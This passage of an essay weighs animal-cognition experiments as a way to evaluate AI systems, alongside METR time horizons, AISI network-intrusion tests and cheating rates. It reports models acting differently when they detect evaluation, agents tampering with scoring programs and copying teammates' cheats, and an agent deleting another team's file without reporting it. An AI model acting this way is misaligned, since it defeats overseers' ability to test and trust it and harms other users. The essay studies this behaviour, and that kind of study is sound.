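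Another objection is that researchers drew up the list of abilities with humans in mind. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, describe many experiments testing whether apes follow a pointing finger to hidden food. Most apes do so unreliably. But wild apes compete for food and have little reason to tell each other where it is, so the question suits humans better than apes. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, observe that researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are "wingless crows".

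This objection has less force for language models, which learn from human writing and mostly do human work. If people want to know whether an AI system can save a tool for later, it is reasonable to test that. But it would be a mistake to treat the list as complete, or to assume that a machine that matches people's scores works as people do. Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it is as accurate as people and "human-like" if it also shows similar uncertainty and makes similar errors.

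Barton and Barrett go further in their main objection, arguing that an animal's abilities are inseparable from its body and way of life. On this view, eyes, beaks and hands are part of an animal's cognition, so experimenters should not treat them as a nuisance to remove. Bräuer and colleagues add that skills do not come as a fixed set, because a species can excel at one kind of problem and do poorly at another. If they are right, there may be no general planning ability for a test to measure.

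Whether scores behave as though they came from one ability is something researchers can check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did so with 1,040 questions of eight kinds and three families of fairly small open-weight models. They compared statistical models of the results that assumed one, two, three or four underlying abilities. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, both of which a question may require:

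P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ is the logistic curve Burden and colleagues used. The first ability concerns single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what each would change. The second concerns the whole problem, such as which situations the planner could ever reach and what must happen on every route to the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

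Including the second ability improved the prediction of unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so leading models may differ. Some failures also came from difficulty expressing an answer. A probe trained on the models' internal activity classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. Still, the study partly supports Barton and Barrett, because a single planning score can obscure a weakness that persists in larger models. A claim about planning should therefore specify the kind of planning. The objection about bodies is weaker for a language model, since the same model can answer in text or control a robot, although its scores may differ greatly between the two.

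The last objection is that the animal findings are themselves uncertain. Barton and Barrett list planning by crows among the open disputes. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that most species tested on transitive inference pass easily, but *Transitive inference in non-humans?* (Phillips, 2022) questions whether the ability is so common. Allen (2006) describes a long argument over whether such animals reason or rely on association. In the word-pair design, A always earns a reward and G never does, and some of that value may spread to their neighbours, making B seem better than F. Drake University's *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, affected only the pigeons that were not relying on reward values. Pigeons may therefore pass the same test in different ways.

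If a pigeon can pass the test by association alone, GPT-4o's failure does not show that it cannot reason. The dispute over crows is a good reason not to use "a crow can do this" as a standard for machines. The designs are still useful for separating competing explanations, and researchers can often agree that a design does this even when they disagree about how to explain the crow's behavior.

Small samples are a related problem. The crow and raven planning studies each tested about four birds. Rane and colleagues note that comparing each animal with itself under different conditions can give clear results with as few as two subjects, but such results show what those individuals did, not what is typical of their species. AI researchers can run far more trials without testing more subjects. Bose's 41,904 trials came from only three models, so they measure those models precisely but provide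 little evidence about others.

### Models that suspect a test

All these controls assume that the subject would behave the same way outside the test. Studies that Bose reviews found that reasoning models can detect when they are being evaluated and may change their behaviour as a result. The models refused more requests when they seemed to be under audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. In Bose's own experiment, the prompt deliberately revealed that it was a test, and he has not established whether gpt-oss-120B would have reacted to subtler signs.

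A model that detects a test resembles Clever Hans because it responds to a cue the experimenter did not mean to give. But Hans got the answer from his cue and could not perform without it, whereas a model may learn only that it is being tested. The model keeps whatever ability it has, but may use it differently. Pfungst could remove Hans's cue with blinders or a different questioner. With a model, the cue may be the test itself, such as an arena full of coloured balls or a tidy puzzle with one solution, and changing the questioner would not hide it.

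## What the tests say about risky behaviour by AI agents

Researchers test AI systems mostly to learn what the systems will do when nobody is testing them. One worry is that an agent might cause serious harm on its own initiative, meaning without anybody asking it to. The argument that animal experiments could help to detect such an agent runs as follows:

1. The agent would have to pursue a goal through many steps, improvise with whatever was at hand, pass up small gains for larger ones later, and keep track of things it could not perceive.
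2. Animal experiments test these abilities separately and rule out simpler explanations for success.
3. An agent that starts to pass the experiments has therefore gained something it would need to cause serious harm, and an agent that fails them still lacks it.
4. The results could therefore give early warning, or some reassurance.

The researchers who promote these tests claim less than this. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) write in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that one reason to give AI psychological tests is to learn what it can and cannot do "so that we can improve it and use it safely". Voudouris goes further in an article on evaluating AI, writing that better tests and statistical methods can "ensure that future AI systems are reliable and safe before they are deployed".

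The article's example is a self-driving car that has driven on roads with different amounts of fog and different numbers of bends. From its results, researchers can estimate how well the car handles each and predict how it will do in new conditions. Such predictions could prevent accidents, although no test can ensure that they will. But the example does not support the claim that these tests would detect an agent that might set out to hurt people, because a car that crashes in fog does not intend any harm.

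### Would harm require these abilities?

An agent with an elaborate plan would need to carry it through many steps, and would probably have to improvise when something went wrong. Keeping track of hidden objects and being able to wait matter less for software agents than for animals. An agent that loses track of a file can list the folder's contents again, whereas a dog can't see through a barrier. Waiting is also easy for a program because it doesn't get hungry.

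An agent can also do damage with very little planning. In a test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The same few steps could have caused serious harm if the file had been more important. A test of long-term planning would not identify such an agent.

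Only well-controlled animal experiments separate one ability from another. The visible and hidden versions of the O-PIAAGETS tasks do this, for example, but a single score from the Animal-AI arena reflects both reasoning and steering.

Voudouris and colleagues favour testing abilities rather than single tasks. This still makes sense, because an agent might cause harm on its own initiative in a situation that no developer had thought to test. If a general ability exists and a test measures it, the score should help predict the agent's behaviour in that situation too, but whether it does so in practice depends on the test's predictive validity.

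### Do the scores predict behaviour elsewhere?

Researchers could give 20 or 30 models both an animal-derived test and a set of long, realistic jobs, and see whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other. They would have to adjust for general ability, because newer models do better at almost everything. An animal-derived test is worth running only if it predicts something that an ordinary benchmark does not. The marshmallow test lost much of its apparent power to predict children's achievement when researchers made similar adjustments.

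The studies of Animal-AI, O-PIAAGETS and CheeseBench mostly compared their subjects with one another, with children or with published results for rodents. Burden and colleagues showed that their statistical model could predict results it had not used, but those results came from the same collection of tasks and from invented agents. This is evidence that the method works inside the arena, but it does not show how an agent with a given score would behave at work.

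Some of the existing scores would be bad predictors. In CheeseBench's shuttle box, most of the stronger models did far worse than a weaker one, so ranking models by their scores on this test would put them in roughly the wrong order of ability. Scores from the radial arm maze gave a much more plausible ranking. Predictive validity therefore has to be established separately for each test.

A test can also be too easy for a pass to serve as a warning of risky behaviour. A very simple learning program mastered the shuttle box, and a small model mastered short shell games after training on them. Neither result means the program is closer to carrying out a long project of its own.

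### Measuring long tasks directly

A more direct way to find out whether an agent can pursue a goal over many steps is to give it real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this mainly with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the method set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives each task a length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

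P(success) = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. To use invented numbers, if h is two hours and b is 0.7, the agent should complete about 80% of half-hour tasks and about 20% of eight-hour tasks.

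A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed around a third, always failed another third and sometimes completed the rest.

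By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

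The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff thought none of the results were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The speed of progress is better established than any one model's exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would make a horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

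Horizons can also fail to predict performance in ordinary jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates came from a general index of benchmark scores rather than METR's measurements, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the answer.

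METR's tasks are much closer to real work than a maze is. If results on them can still overstate by a large factor what an agent will manage in a company, researchers would need strong evidence before using maze scores to make the same prediction.

### Strong in software, weak with dishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the 12th, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

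These results are strong evidence that the model can pursue a difficult goal through many steps in software, and they come from observing it do so rather than from its behaviour in a maze. They do not mean that anybody could use the public version of the model to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

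The same model does far worse at some simple physical tasks, such as loading the dishwasher in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test. On that robot, it might well fail the crows' stick-joining task because it could not hold the sticks.

Steering and grip do not explain every difference of this kind. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older 32-step AISI network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. Yet it never completed the longer of Berman and colleagues' hallway courses. It had to plan that course entirely in advance, but an agent working on a network gets a response to each command. A model that is poor at planning a whole route without feedback may therefore still be good at reaching a distant goal one step at a time.

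Failing a crow task therefore gives no assurance about what an agent can do in software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents able to break into a network fail the stick task 90% of the time and agents unable to do so fail it 95% of the time. A failure would then raise the odds that an agent is unable to break in by a factor of only 1.06. A failure would be much more informative if the agent were known to be able to handle the sticks, but it would still be evidence about a task with sticks rather than about what the agent can do in software.

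### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

All these tests measure capability, which is what a system can do. To cause serious harm on its own initiative, an agent would also need the propensity, which is a tendency to cause such harm when it has a choice.

Waiting for a second marshmallow does not show a harmful goal or a wish for power. Cuttlefish wait for shrimp, and a reinforcement learning agent waits if its designer has set the discount factor high enough. Patience helps with any goal whose reward comes late. It would make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous, but a test of patience cannot show which goal the agent has. The network tests have the same limit, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy as a task assigned by AISI.

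The AI safety company Gray Swan measures one kind of propensity more directly, by recording how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, such as by deleting another team's file. The score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows five of the 20 models the company had tested by early December 2026, including those with the lowest and highest rates.

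| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

So the model that broke into Zero Energy every time cheated the least. Its capability was a very poor guide to its propensity, at least for this kind of misbehaviour.

Some of the difference in cheating rates between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash may reflect ability rather than propensity, since a model that can do the job properly has less reason to cheat. Running only tasks that every model can complete honestly would help to separate the two. Averages can also mislead, because a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%, even if that scenario resembled its actual work. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

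It is also uncertain how far these rates predict more serious misconduct. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". The view is plausible, but it is a claim about predictive validity and needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about mazes. An agent that takes a shortcut to finish its user's task has not adopted a harmful goal of its own.

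There is some evidence that cheating carries over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. This does not show that cheating carries over to tasks with higher stakes. The results also show that agents' tendency to cheat depends heavily on circumstances, so a rate measured in one setting may be far too low for another.

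### What the animal designs could still add

The methods of animal experiments may be more useful than the scores. When an agent misbehaves, its developers need to know why before they can predict what it will do in other circumstances, just as an observer would need to know how Romanes's cat opened the latch before predicting whether it could open a different one. Controlled variation, in which the experimenter changes one thing at a time, works as well for studying what an agent tends to do as for studying what it can do.

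In some of Vaid's experiments, the only difference between conditions was the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. So the agents were not just learning which methods the checker would let through. If they had been, the "rejected" label should have stopped them.

Researchers could use the same approach to find out why an agent deleted the other team's file. The agent may not have noticed that anybody was using the file, or it may have noticed and put its own task first. These explanations predict different behaviour if the researchers change the scenario.

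| Change to the scenario | If the agent had not noticed | If it had put its own task first |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent notice says the file is in use | Leaves the file alone | Still deletes it |
| Deleting unused files would free enough space | May still delete the file | Probably deletes the unused files instead |

Gray Swan's average counts an agent as cheating whether it failed to notice that something was in use or ignored the notice. In the first case, the agent may only need better information about who is using what. Ignoring the notice is a more worrying tendency, which clearer labels would not correct.

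The designs could also help explain results on long tasks. METR summarises an agent's performance as a single length of time, its time horizon, but two agents with the same horizon may fail for different reasons. One may lose track of earlier results, while the other gets stuck when the usual tool is missing. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

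Researchers could label each task with its demands, as Burden and colleagues did for tasks with hidden food. The labels might include how many earlier results the agent must remember and whether it has to find a substitute for a missing tool. Researchers could then estimate each ability separately and predict which new tasks the agent would fail. Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers can also retrain an AI system on different data to see which experience produced an error.

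Animal-derived tests are probably most useful for robots. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse has to deal with hidden objects, transparent barriers and things that roll away, so the test resembles the job and its score is more likely to predict what the robot will do. A robot that loses track of a person who has stepped behind a shelf could injure them without planning or intending harm. The controls from O-PIAAGETS would show whether the robot had forgotten the person, failed to see them or failed to stop in time, and each fault needs a different repair.
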